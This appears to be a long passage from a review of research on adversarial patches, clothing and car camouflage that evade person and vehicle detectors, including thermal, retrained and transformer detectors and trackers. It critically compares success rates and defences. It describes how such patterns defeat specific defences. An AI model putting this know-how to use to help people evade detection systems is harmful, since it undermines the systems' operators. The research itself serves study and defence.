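A pattern can also work with one camera and fail with another at the same spot, because each camera's built-in processor fills in missing colours, removes noise and adjusts colour balance differently. Wei, Wang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (2024), photographed the same scenes with a Sony camera, a Canon camera and four makes of phone, taking 20 pictures of each pattern with each device. They ran the pictures through a version of YOLOv5 with extra training on pedestrians.

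Thys and colleagues' pattern hid the person in seven of the 20 Canon pictures, four of the Sony ones and none of the iPhone ones. With so few pictures, the smaller differences may be due to chance. Random noise did not hide the person in any picture.

To make a pattern that worked on every camera, Wei and colleagues trained a network with six adjustable settings to imitate a camera's processor. The computer alternated between improving the pattern and changing the settings to make the pattern fail. The final pattern succeeded in 90 to 100 per cent of pictures on all six devices. A version computed without the simulated camera succeeded in 55 to 85 per cent, so the simulation helped, but most of the advantage over the 2019 pattern had other causes. One likely cause is that Wei and colleagues designed their pattern for the same detector they tested it on.

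The researchers argue that camera processing naturally weakens these patterns, but their own digital results are less clear. Four simulated camera settings all raised the success rate of the 2019 pattern, from 20 per cent to between 23 and 38 per cent. Random noise also succeeded more often with these settings, which suggests that the processing made people harder to detect in general.

In Wei and colleagues' tests, T-SEA hid people in at most 5 per cent of the pictures from any of these six devices, but it succeeded in 81 to 98 per cent of the AdvReal photographs. Both teams used a form of YOLOv5. Wei and colleagues used a single patch a fifth of the person's height, while the AdvReal team covered the top and trousers with copies of the patch. The difference in results may therefore be due more to the amount of patterned cloth than to the camera.

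### Results on newer detectors

YOLOv2 dates from 2017 and YOLOv3 from 2018, so success against them mainly shows how the designs developed. There is less camera evidence on newer detectors. In *DAP*, Guesmi and colleagues (2024) designed a patch to withstand creases and reported 82 per cent success against YOLOv7 in digital tests. In physical tests, they reported 65 per cent success against YOLOv3-tiny, a much smaller detector that can run inside a smart camera. The physical tests used 100 samples of a person holding a printed patch, so they did not test it as clothing.

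Zhou and colleagues provide the best physical evidence of transfer. They designed their outfit for YOLOv3 and ran the recorded videos through four other detectors. The outfit worked in 84 per cent of frames against YOLOv8, released in 2023, 81 per cent against YOLOX, and 63 per cent against Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector. The paper gives no figures for whole clips on the newer detectors.

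The main results for the latest detectors come from simulation. AdvReal tested patterns made for older detectors by dressing computer-generated people in them and placing them 1 to 4 metres from a virtual camera. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Pattern | YOLOv5 (2020) | YOLOv8 (2023) | YOLOv11 (2024) | YOLOv12 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Thys and colleagues | 52 | 43 | 23 | 16 |
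| Xu and colleagues | 44 | 35 | 28 | 16 |
| Hu and colleagues | 69 | 28 | 22 | 20 |
| AdvReal | 74 | 67 | 68 | 70 |

The three older patterns lose most of their effect on the newer detectors, but AdvReal's own pattern works about as well on YOLOv12 as on YOLOv8. Newer detectors therefore seem to resist old patterns but remain vulnerable to new ones. The paper's abstract presents the 70 per cent figure as a physical result, but the figure appears among the digital tests. For physical attacks on YOLOv12, the paper gives example pictures but no success rate.

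In many of these successes, the detector may still have found the person. The AdvReal team counted a success if no confident box overlapped the person's true box by at least half, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. They also tried a stricter rule that counted any confident box with an overlap of at least a tenth as a detection. For a pattern made for Faster R-CNN and tested on it, the success rate fell from 99.6 per cent to 6.7 per cent, because Faster R-CNN had usually still drawn a confident but poorly fitting "person" box over part of the wearer. The equivalent rate for YOLOv2 fell from 87 to 45 per cent. A badly placed box could still set off an alarm that responds to any person in view. Zhou and colleagues used the stricter overlap rule, so their figures come closer to measuring how often the person was hidden.

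Success in simulation may also be a poor guide to which patterns will work in practice. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) tests patterns on 14,651 photographs of road signs, matching each pattern to the sign's angle, lighting and partial obstructions. Existing attacks failed on most of these images, and their success rates on a simpler synthetic version of the test correlated poorly with their rates on the realistic one. Patterns on clothing are harder to simulate than patterns on rigid signs, so the 70 per cent figure against YOLOv12 is weak evidence about people walking past real cameras until there is a camera test with counted results.

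## Adversarial clothing against retrained detectors, thermal cameras and trackers

The clothing tests described so far used ordinary detectors on single frames from ordinary cameras. An operator who expects patterned clothes can retrain the detector to resist them, add a thermal camera, or use a tracker to follow people through frames where the detector misses them. Retraining defeats most clothes designed to evade the old detector, but a designer with access to the retrained detector can still make clothes that evade it. Some clothing also hides people from thermal cameras in most frames. There is much less evidence about trackers.

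### Training on adversarial examples

Ordinary training adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors on a set of photographs. Adversarial training adjusts them to reduce its errors on the most damaging versions of those photographs:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta\in B}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's internal numbers, $x$ is a photograph, $y$ is the correct answer and $\delta$ is a change to the photograph. $L$ measures the error in the model's output $f_\theta(x+\delta)$, and $B$ is the set of allowed changes. The attacker looks for the allowed change that causes the largest error (the maximum), and the defender chooses $\theta$ to make that largest error as small as possible (the minimum). Finding the true maximum would take too long, so the computer takes a few steps towards it, adjusts the model,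 and repeats this across the training set.

Suppose one version of a detector has an error of 0.1 on ordinary photographs and 0.9 on the worst altered ones, while another has errors of 0.2 and 0.4. Ordinary training would lead to the first version and adversarial training to the second, so making a detector more resistant to attack can reduce its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

The choice of $B$ determines what the model learns to resist. Most researchers allow a faint change to every pixel, for example up to 4 steps on a brightness scale of 255. A printed shirt instead makes a large change to a small part of the image. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains the detector on both kinds of change. It places a patch at a random position on about half the objects in each training image, divides each patch into 64 squares and keeps the half that most affect the detector's error. It also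 adds faint noise to the whole image. If the position weren't random, the detector could learn to find objects by looking for the patch. The training images contain no adversarial clothing.

The researchers tested Faster R-CNN in simulation. They computed new attacks for each version of the detector, with full access to that version. The table gives average precision as a percentage, so higher is better for the defender. The camouflage is a 2023 clothing texture that resembles ordinary camouflage.

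| Training | Ordinary photographs | Patch of Thys and colleagues | Texture of Hu and colleagues | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial, faint noise only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT reduced detection performance on ordinary photographs by less than one point. On simulated people in ordinary clothes, average precision rose from 86.4 to 92.5 per cent. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for training against faint noise alone, according to the appendix to *PBCAT*.

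Training on square patches alone gave almost no protection against clothing, with scores of 1.6 per cent for the texture and 0.8 per cent for the camouflage. Larger patches didn't solve this. In one comparison, doubling the patch's width cut the score against the texture from 51 to 25 per cent, perhaps because large patches hid too much of each object for the detector to learn from. The faint noise was therefore essential, although it doesn't resemble a patterned shirt. This suggests that the retrained detector relied less on fragile features and had not just become familiar with strange clothes.

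The small loss of accuracy may not apply to the YOLO detectors used in many clothing tests. Li and colleagues left these out because their method starts from an image network that has already had adversarial training, and none was available for YOLO. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) replaced YOLOv8's image network with a more suitable one and retrained the detector against faint noise. It scored only 66 per cent on ordinary photographs, compared with 96 per cent for Faster R-CNN after the same kind of training. The replacement network may account for part of the gap, but an operator with a YOLO system could lose much more accuracy than the PBCAT results suggest.

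### One outfit against nine defences

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested real shirts and trousers against nine defences for Faster R-CNN. One was adversarial training with faint noise. Most of the others were designed to remove suspicious areas from the image or limit unusually strong signals inside the detector.

The researchers made one outfit for the undefended detector, one for the adversarially trained version and one for a version that limits strong internal signals. They designed a fourth, the common outfit, to fool all three versions. Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. An attack succeeded if no "person" box with a confidence above 0.5 overlapped the wearer by at least half. The table shows the percentage of frames in which the attack succeeded and leaves out the third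 outfit.

| Defence | Outfit made for undefended detector | Outfit made for retrained detector | Common outfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 68 | 96 |
| Adversarial training | 5 | 77 | 65 |
| Smoothing sharp contrasts | 28 | 79 | 83 |
| Filtering irregular detail | 25 | 51 | 70 |
| Adding a protective frame to the image | 73 | 71 | 81 |
| Replacing areas of irregular detail | 79 | 84 | 88 |
| Limiting strong internal signals | 95 | 47 | 98 |
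| Limiting signals in suspicious areas | 92 | 66 | 95 |
| Finding and removing patches (two methods) | 96 | 68 | 96 |

The adversarially trained detector missed people wearing the first outfit in only 5 per cent of frames, but missed those wearing the outfit designed to fool it in 77 per cent. That outfit was less effective against the undefended detector. The common outfit largely avoided this trade-off. It matched the first outfit against the undefended detector, and the adversarially trained detector still missed its wearers in 65 per cent of frames.

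Both patch-finding methods gave the same rates as no defence for every outfit. They were trained to find patches and apparently did not treat a patterned outfit as one. Before making the clothes, the researchers had shown in simulation that enlarging a square patch by half could cancel the benefit of a defence that limits strong internal signals. Tests on small patches can therefore make a defence look much more effective than it would be against clothing.

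The common outfit succeeded in at least 70 per cent of frames against the seven defences left out of its design. All seven were additions to the same Faster R-CNN detector, which the designers could inspect. The result is good evidence that clothing can overcome a defence it was not designed to beat, but it does not show that the outfit would work on an unfamiliar detector.

The test was also small. The rates are all consistent with 128 frames per outfit, and neighbouring frames of one person turning are unlikely to be independent. From the front, the common outfit succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against every defence, but most defences worked better from the side, where the camera sees less of the pattern. Distance reduced the outfit's success against most defences, but not against adversarial training, probably because the retrained detector was worse at finding small figures.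 Retraining may therefore help the operator less at longer range, even though the camera captures less of the pattern's detail there.

Zhang and colleagues did not test PBCAT, so the two sets of results are hard to compare directly. In simulation, their clothing reduced the noise-trained Faster R-CNN to an average precision of 6 per cent. The two clothing patterns in the PBCAT tests reduced the same type of detector to 30 and 40 per cent. Zhang and colleagues did not require their pattern to repeat or look natural, which gave the search more freedom. PBCAT might therefore score well below 60 per cent against this kind of clothing.

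### What the designer knows

The 2026 study by Zhang, Chang and colleagues combined adversarial training with a filter. The filter separates an image into levels of fine and coarse detail and blurs areas where the detail is unusually strong. If an attacker changes each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, the strength of the resulting detail $D_i$ at level $i$ is limited to

$$|D_i|\leq 2^{i}\epsilon$$

Stronger patterns are easier for the filter to find, while a very faint pattern can pass through but resembles the noise that the detector has been trained to resist.

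The researchers computed simulated attacks against the whole system. Adding the filter raised the retrained detector's average precision from 29 to 70 per cent against the texture of Hu and colleagues, and from 40 to 55 per cent against the camouflage. It also increased processing time on the researchers' graphics card from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds per image. This reduced the speed from about 44 images a second to 18, which could matter to an operator with many cameras.

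They then ran tests on 192 video frames of each of two real outfits that other researchers had designed to fool the undefended detector. Without a defence, average precision was 0.2 per cent for one outfit and 6 per cent for the other. Adversarial training alone raised these figures to 99 and 100 per cent, so the filter could barely improve them.

This agrees with the 5 per cent success rate in the nine-defence study. Clothes designed for an ordinary detector are nearly useless against the retrained version, but clothes designed with access to that version can still work in most frames. A passer-by would rarely have that access. The operator can also retrain the detector again after the shirt is printed, when the wearer can no longer change the pattern.

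### Clothing for visible-light and thermal cameras

An ordinary camera records reflected light, so a pattern printed on a shirt appears in the image. A thermal camera mainly records the infrared radiation that surfaces emit, which depends on their temperature and material. Red and blue areas of the same shirt have almost the same temperature and emit almost the same radiation, so the printed pattern largely disappears from the thermal image. The wearer still stands out if she is warmer than her surroundings.

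To mislead both visible-light and thermal cameras, a garment must change the wearer's thermal image as well as her visible appearance. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, divided a shirt and trousers between printed areas and areas that alter the thermal image. Each point on the clothes can serve only one purpose, so they used a computer to work out how to divide the cloth as well as which colours to print.

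The researchers designed outfits for four kinds of system. Three combine visible and thermal information by merging the images at the start, features partway through the model, or detections at the end. The fourth runs a separate YOLOv11 detector for each camera. The table gives the percentage of people each detector missed.

| Detector | Simulation | Real adversarial clothes | Ordinary clothes |
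|---|---|---|---|
| Images merged at the start | 100.0 | 73.5 | 15.2 |
| Features merged partway | 100.0 | 76.5 | 19.6 |
| Detections merged at the end | 99.8 | 79.2 | 15.3 |
| YOLOv11, visible light | 98.8 | 61.2 | 9.4 |
| YOLOv11, thermal | 99.4 | 64.4 | 11.6 |

The average success rate was 99.6 per cent in simulation and 71.0 per cent with real clothes. The physical test was broader than most, with five volunteers, 116 videos and 5,220 pairs of images. It covered indoor and outdoor scenes from morning to nightfall, all viewing directions, and distances from 2 to 15 metres. Clothes with the same kinds of areas arranged at random did no better than ordinary clothes, so nearly all the effect came from the computed arrangement.

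The detectors missed an average of 14 per cent of people in ordinary clothes, partly because the confidence threshold was high, at 0.6. The adversarial clothes hid about two-thirds of the people the detectors would otherwise have found.

Separate detectors give the operator another advantage, because the system can raise an alert if either one finds a person. If the visible-light detector misses the wearer with probability $a$ and the thermal one with probability $b$, then

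$$\max(0,\,a+b-1)\leq P(\text{both miss})\leq\min(a,b)$$

With miss rates of 61.2 and 64.4 per cent, the two detectors both miss the wearer between 25.6 and 61.2 per cent of the time, or 39 per cent if their errors are independent. The separate rates therefore overstate how well the clothing would hide someone from a system that needs only one of the detectors to find them.

The designer also has to anticipate how the system combines its cameras. In simulation, outfits designed for a single merged system succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time against the separate YOLOv11 detectors. A pattern designed for all four kinds of system succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time against each, and between 76 and 99 per cent of the time against four systems not used in the design. Zhu and colleagues also report success rates of at least 70 per cent against each of eight defences, which included an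 early form of adversarial training but not PBCAT.

### A pattern that appears when heated

A pattern that hides someone from a detector may attract people's attention. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, made a T-shirt that looks plain black until the wearer switches on its heating. The heat reveals a coloured pattern and changes the shirt's thermal image.

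The pattern began to appear after 30 seconds and was complete within 50, so the wearer has to know about a camera in advance. Anyone watching during or after the change can see the pattern. The researchers filmed the shirt in a room, a lift, a shopping centre and a street. The shirt worked at viewing angles of up to 35 degrees and distances of up to about 30 metres. Farther away, the visible-light detector could find the wearer again, but the thermal detector still missed them.

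Long and colleagues report a success rate above 80 per cent in real surveillance settings, but they show example pictures of the physical tests rather than giving counts. In digital tests, the patch succeeded 38 to 54 per cent of the time on one set of visible-light photographs, depending on the detector, and 80 to 89 per cent of the time on one set of thermal images. The digital patch covered no more than 30 per cent of the body, and the researchers made shirts only from the ten best patches, which may explain part of the difference between the digital and physical results. Even so, the 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence than the counted results of Zhu and colleagues.

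### Following someone through missed frames

All the success rates above are measured per image or frame, but surveillance software often has to follow a person over time. Dela Cruz and colleagues point out in their survey that missing a person in one frame may have little practical effect if the system recovers their identity later.

Suppose ByteTrack gives a woman in patterned clothes the number 7. If the detector misses her for 20 frames, ByteTrack can give her 7 again when she reappears near her predicted position, because the gap is within its 30-frame limit. If the detector misses her for 45 frames, she gets a new number and the system may count her as two people.

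A tracker can also confuse two people who cross paths. Suppose it has numbered a woman 7 and a man 8. If the detector misses the woman as they pass each other, the tracker may attach the number 7 to the man, and an alert about her could then follow him. This error is called an identity switch. Tracking tests usually also count an identity switch when a person gets a new number after a gap in detection.

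A high miss rate does not guarantee either error. If clothing hides its wearer in 86 per cent of frames, and misses are independent from frame to frame, the chance of 30 consecutive misses is $0.86^{30}$, or about 1 per cent. Real misses tend to cluster, which makes long gaps more likely. But the detector may find the wearer when she turns sideways, and a tracker that compares clothing might recognise a distinctive pattern more easily than a plain shirt.

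The usual definition of success can also overstate the effect on a tracker. The nine-defence study counted a wearer as hidden if her detection score was below 0.5, and Zhu and colleagues used 0.6. But ByteTrack also uses lower-scoring boxes to continue a path, so if the score falls from 0.8 to 0.3 partway through a scene, the attack may count as a success while the tracker continues to follow the wearer.

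Some attacks target how trackers match people across frames. In their survey, Dela Cruz and colleagues cite *Tracklet-Switch* (2021), which makes trackers confuse people's identities, and *PapMOT* (2024), which extended attacks on identity matching to printed patches. They also note far fewer attacks on multi-person trackers than on detectors. They do not compare these attacks' success rates, so the survey offers little evidence of how often clothing would cause lasting identity errors in a real system.

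The survey also suggests that the software could treat an unexpected break in a path, or a disagreement between the visible and thermal cameras, as a sign of an attack. Clothing that deceived only one camera could then draw attention to its wearer. Ordinary obstacles and sensor faults would cause similar signs, so the operator would have to accept some false alarms.

### Transformer detectors and vision-language models

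A transformer-based detector can compare distant parts of an image directly, so it might use a person's head and feet even when a pattern covers the torso. In several tests, transformers resisted attacks better than other detectors. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports that an attack using only a detector's scores suppressed 89.7 per cent of detections by Faster R-CNN and 77.5 per cent by YOLOv5, but only 59.1 per cent by the transformer-based YOLOS. When Long and colleagues tested their heat-activated design in visible-light photographs, its success rate was 38 per cent against DETR, another transformer, and 47 to 54 per cent against three other detectors.

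Other results show that using a transformer does not by itself make a detector robust. Li and colleagues tested DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, against the patch method of Thys and colleagues. Without adversarial training, its average precision was 2.4 per cent, compared with 37.3 per cent for Faster R-CNN. Retraining with PBCAT raised DN-DETR's average precision to 56.3 per cent, but it scored only 16.8 per cent against the texture of Hu and colleagues.

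The newer RF-DETR did much better. In tests by Zhang, Chang and colleagues, it kept an average precision of 73 per cent under the same type of patch attack, compared with 37 per cent for Faster R-CNN. Their filter raised RF-DETR's precision to 89 per cent. RF-DETR builds on an image network trained on a very large and varied collection of pictures. That training may explain more of its resistance than the transformer design does, since DN-DETR is also a transformer. However, this test used a patch, and patches were a poor guide to how other detectors handled clothing.

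Newer clothing designs also work against recent detectors. In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) built a camouflage pattern from small tiles, using a computer to choose the tiles and their arrangement. They report an average success rate of 86.2 per cent in tests that included two transformer-based detectors. In simulation, a pattern designed for YOLOv8 succeeded 63 per cent of the time against YOLO26, a 2026 detector that the researchers had not used to design it.

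In simulation, the success rate still fell with distance, from 96 per cent at 3 metres to 61 per cent at 9 metres. The rate for random camouflage rose from 17 to 32 per cent over the same range, so the computed pattern's advantage shrank from 79 to 29 percentage points. Wang and colleagues also made real clothes, which succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time from most directions, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

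A vision-language model can describe an image or answer questions about it. It could report a person in a patterned shirt without drawing a box, so a pattern that lowers a detector's box score may not hide the wearer from it. But such models also use trained image networks, and researchers have designed physical patches against them. Long and colleagues cite *PhysPatch* (2025), an attack on multimodal language models for autonomous driving. The 2026 clothing tests above used only detectors, so they don't measure whether surveillance cameras with vision-language models resist such clothing better. That would also depend on how the operator sets up the system. If the camera sends an image to the language model only after a detector finds someone, clothing that fools the detector also keeps the wearer's image from reaching the language model.

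## A full-size car wrapped in adversarial camouflage

A pattern on a car's rigid body does not crease as it would on a shirt, and it can cover nearly all of the painted surface. But wrapping a real car is expensive, so researchers often test camouflage on miniatures. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale models of an Audi for its real-world tests. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) used a projector and 3D-printed scenes, and reports 100 per cent success on a small number of samples.

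In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?* (2026), Di, Cai and colleagues wrapped a real Peugeot 307 in adversarial camouflage. They believe this is the first measured test of camouflage covering a full-size car's whole body. Some detectors missed the wrapped car more often than the bare one, but the effect was much smaller than in simulation.

### From a simulated car to a Peugeot

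The researchers started with a pattern that an earlier project had optimised in simulation to fool YOLOv3, using a 3D model of a different car. To fit it to the Peugeot, they matched the bonnet, doors, roof and boot of the two cars, then moved, turned and resized each piece separately:

$$\begin{pmatrix}x'\\y'\end{pmatrix}=s\,R(\theta)\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}t_x\\t_y\end{pmatrix}$$

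$(x,y)$ is a point in the original piece and $(x',y')$ is its new position. $R(\theta)$ turns the piece by an angle $\theta$, $s$ resizes it, and $t_x$ and $t_y$ shift it. Because each piece has its own values, neighbouring pieces no longer line up, so the researchers used software to blend the seams. The pattern was sized for a 1:24 model, so they used a neural network to enlarge it and fill in detail. They printed the result on matte film to reduce glare.

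The researchers photographed the car outdoors with its front facing north, south, east and west in turn. For each direction, they walked around it at a shorter and a longer distance, neither given in metres, and took more pictures from a roof about two storeys up. This produced 394 photographs of the bare and wrapped car. About a week passed between the two sets while the film was printed and fitted.

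Six detectors processed the photographs at a confidence threshold of 0.25. All had standard training on COCO, a public collection of labelled everyday photographs. The table gives their miss rates as percentages.

| Detector | Bare car | Wrapped car | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 3.87 | 17.00 | +13.13 |
| YOLOv8 | 4.66 | 10.50 | +5.84 |
| YOLO11 | 4.39 | 7.35 | +2.96 |
| RT-DETR (a transformer) | 0.00 | 2.50 | +2.50 |
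| SSD | 14.10 | 12.70 | −1.40 |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.60 | 10.40 | −3.20 |

### Simulation, scale model and real car

Di and colleagues compare these results with those from a simulation and a scale model for three of the detectors. Each cell shows the miss rate without the camouflage, then with it.

| Setting | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 28.78 → 59.50 | 29.20 → 63.20 | 13.09 → 63.27 |
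| 1:24 model | 31.56 → 19.84 | 39.66 → 47.29 | 32.78 → 62.78 |
| Real car | 3.87 → 17.00 | 4.66 → 10.50 | 0.00 → 2.50 |

The size of the loss depends on how one allows for the different baselines. YOLOv5's miss rate rose by 31 percentage points in simulation and 13 on the real car, so Di and colleagues conclude that the effect shrank by about 60 per cent. But the miss rate only doubled in simulation, while it more than quadrupled on the real car. Neither comparison allows for the fact that camouflage cannot hide a car that the detector already misses. A fairer measure is the share of otherwise successful detections that the camouflage prevented:

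$$h=\frac{m_c-m_b}{1-m_b}$$

where $m_b$ is the miss rate for the bare car and $m_c$ the rate for the camouflaged one. By this measure, the effect fell from 43 to 14 per cent for YOLOv5, from 48 to 6 per cent for YOLOv8 and from 58 to 2.5 per cent for RT-DETR. The formula assumes that the two sets of pictures were otherwise equally difficult.

The high baselines also suggest that the simulated car was easier to hide. In one photograph of the Peugeot, the wrap lowered a detector's confidence from 0.90 to 0.74, still far above the 0.25 threshold. The same drop would take a car from 0.40 to 0.24, and the detector would miss it. Part of the gap between simulation and reality may therefore come from the detectors' low confidence in the simulated car rather than damage to the pattern.

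On scale models, the camouflage disrupted YOLOv5 mostly by causing wrong boxes rather than by hiding the car. The detector missed fewer camouflaged models than bare ones, but its precision, the share of its boxes that were correct, fell from 97 to 45 per cent. All three detectors also missed about a third or more of the bare models, compared with less than 5 per cent of the bare real cars, so success on a scale model may be weak evidence that the camouflage would work on a full-size car.

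Di and colleagues suggest that RT-DETR resisted the wrap because transformers rely more on overall shape than on local texture. This explanation does not fit their other results, since RT-DETR's miss rate rose more than the two YOLO detectors' did, both in simulation and on the scale model.

### Possible causes of the loss

According to Di and colleagues, fitting the pattern to a different car stretched and cropped it, and enlarging it made it less clear. Printing, daylight and the surface of the film also changed how it looked to the camera. The wheels, windows and headlights remained uncovered, so a detector sometimes labelled the car as another kind of vehicle instead of missing it. These causes are all plausible, but the experiment cannot separate their effects because the car, its size, the material and the surroundings all changed at once.

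Enlarging a pattern should not by itself make it less effective, because a pattern 24 times larger on a car 24 times longer looks the same from 24 times as far away. Any loss must therefore come from detail that the enlarging software blurred or invented, and it matters only if the camera is close enough to record that detail. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020) notes that stretching a small pattern over a simulated car can blur it, and explores repeating the pattern like a mosaic instead. Visible wheels and windows would explain the gap only if the simulated car showed fewer of them.

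A pattern can also lose its effect before it is ever printed. *ACTIVE* (2023) shows an earlier full-car pattern that hid a car in its designers' own images, but in a different graphics engine the detector recognised the car normally. But in *RAUCA* (2024), almost all the camouflages worked better in real photographs than in simulation, probably because of the camera angles chosen. The measured gap between simulation and reality therefore depends partly on which simulator and photographs researchers use.

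A test with thermal cameras suggests that closely matching the simulated car to the real one may prevent much of the loss. In *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) built their simulation from thermal photographs of a Mercedes A200L and tested the stickers on two cars of the same model. They cut the stickers into computed shapes from aluminium film, which emits much less infrared radiation than the car's surface. The table gives the percentage of cars that Faster R-CNN missed.

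| Setting | No stickers | Random shapes | Computed shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2.10 | 18.26 | 96.31 |
| 1:24 model | 19.08 | 35.37 | 84.86 |
| Real cars, engines running | 0.66 | 6.21 | 91.49 |

The real-car figures come from 3,688 images. The comparison with random stickers shows that the computed shapes caused nearly all the effect. But the designers knew which detector they had to fool, and they set its confidence threshold at 0.6, which made the cars easier to hide than at 0.25. Large shapes of a single material probably also survive manufacture better than a detailed colour print. The results show that a large loss is avoidable, but not that using the right car model is enough to avoid it.

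### How much the wrap contributed

Di and colleagues do not say how many of the 394 photographs show the wrapped car. If about half do, SSD missed the car in roughly three fewer photographs when it was wrapped than when it was bare, and Faster R-CNN in about six fewer. The researchers attribute these lower miss rates to the detectors' high baselines, differences in their design and the week between the two sets of photographs. But if a change in light or camera position can lower a miss rate by three points, it can also raise one by that much. The miss rates of YOLO11 and RT-DETR rose by no more than that, so the rises are weak evidence that the wrap worked.

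YOLOv5's rise is harder to dismiss, at about 25 extra misses on the same assumption. But the photographs were taken on one walk around the car, so they are not independent. The test also had no control wrap in random colours, so YOLOv5 may have missed the Peugeot more often because of its unusual colours rather than the adversarial pattern.

Average precision fell for all six detectors, by 1.0 to 5.4 points. But on a stricter version of the measure, which requires boxes to fit the car more closely, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR scored slightly higher on the wrapped car than on the bare one.

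The test covered one car and one pattern, which was made for a 2018 detector. It is reasonable evidence that a pattern designed for a different car can lose most of its simulated effect. It is much weaker evidence of what a designer could achieve with a pattern optimised for the Peugeot and a current detector.

### Evening light and drone photographs

Di and colleagues took another 200 photographs of the wrapped car between late afternoon and twilight. YOLOv5 missed it in 7.6 per cent of them, Faster R-CNN in 0.5 per cent and SSD in none. They conclude that dim light weakens the camouflage by hiding its fine texture from the camera.

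They did not photograph the bare car in the evening, and the daytime results cast doubt on their explanation. If the wrap had merely stopped working, the miss rates for Faster R-CNN and SSD should have returned to about 14 per cent, the daytime rate for the bare car. Instead they fell almost to zero, so the evening photographs were probably easier for these detectors for some other reason. Dim light does not defeat every pattern either, since *RAUCA* reports that its camouflage outperformed the others most clearly at night.

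Di and colleagues also took 26 photographs from a drone. In the examples they show, YOLOv5 labelled the car "snowboard" and Faster R-CNN "bottle", while YOLOv9 and DETR, which were not in the main test, both labelled it "cell phone". The researchers argue that the camouflage works especially well from above, where the patterned roof fills most of the view and the wheels and grille are hidden.

But a bare car's wheels and grille are also hidden from above, and the paper gives neither a miss rate for the drone photographs nor any drone pictures of the bare car. Standard detectors can perform poorly from this angle even without camouflage. A Faster R-CNN trained only on COCO had an average precision of 0.00 on aerial pictures of ordinary cars in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). Those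 cars were probably much smaller in the image than the Peugeot. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025) found a milder version of the problem with traffic cameras, where COCO-trained detectors performed poorly on vehicles seen from higher up. The strange labels may therefore be due as much to the viewpoint as to the wrap.

### Detectors trained on aerial images

A fairer test uses a detector trained to recognise cars from above. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, trained YOLOv3 on aerial photographs and designed patterns to fool it. They tried a printed sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof, and three strips, each 3.2 metres long, on the ground around the car. They filmed three cars from a tenth floor 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres.

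On the street, the roof sheet reduced the detector's average objectness score to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level, depending on the car, the light and whether the car was moving. The ground strips reduced it to 43 per cent for one car and 75 per cent for another. In the car park, the roof sheet reduced it to between 21 and 75 per cent across the three cars. Du and colleagues tested random patterns only in simulation, so it is unclear from the footage how much of the reduction came from simply covering the roof.

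Even a large reduction in a car's score may not hide it. In one example, the strips cut the score from 0.914 to 0.288, still above the 0.25 threshold that Di and colleagues used.

In simulation, the strips had cut scores by 81 per cent and the roof sheet by 71 per cent. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* repeated the simulation and suggests that the roof sheet did better outdoors because it moves with the car, whereas the strips work by altering the background, so a small error in placement or a change of viewpoint can spoil them.

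The repeated simulation also shows that the ranking of the two designs depends on the measure. The strips again cut scores more, but the roof sheet lowered average precision from 56 per cent to 6 per cent, slightly below the 7 per cent for the strips. A random pattern on the roof lowered it to 20 per cent, so most of the roof sheet's effect on average precision did not depend on optimisation.

Hartnett and colleagues fixed printed patches about 1.2 metres square to the roof of a Jeep and filmed it in the California desert, mostly from a drone about 120 metres up. In 22 videos, they found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. The patches did work when pasted digitally into the desert pictures, and the printed versions affected the detectors in close-up phone photographs.

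The likely cause is a mismatch in size. One patch was 160 pixels wide and optimised on satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres, so it represented an object 48 metres across. The printed version was 40 times smaller. In one digital example, shrinking a patch to 89.5 per cent of its original size removed its effect. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by optimising their patterns at roughly real size, on pictures of the street and car park where they later tested them.

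Camouflage that fools a vehicle detector can still give the vehicle away. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, tested 24 digital patches designed to disguise buses, cars, trucks and vans. The patches were on average 24 per cent more detectable than the vehicles they were meant to hide, so an operator could find many of the vehicles by running a second detector trained to spot the patches.

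## Anti-surveillance clothing on sale in 2026

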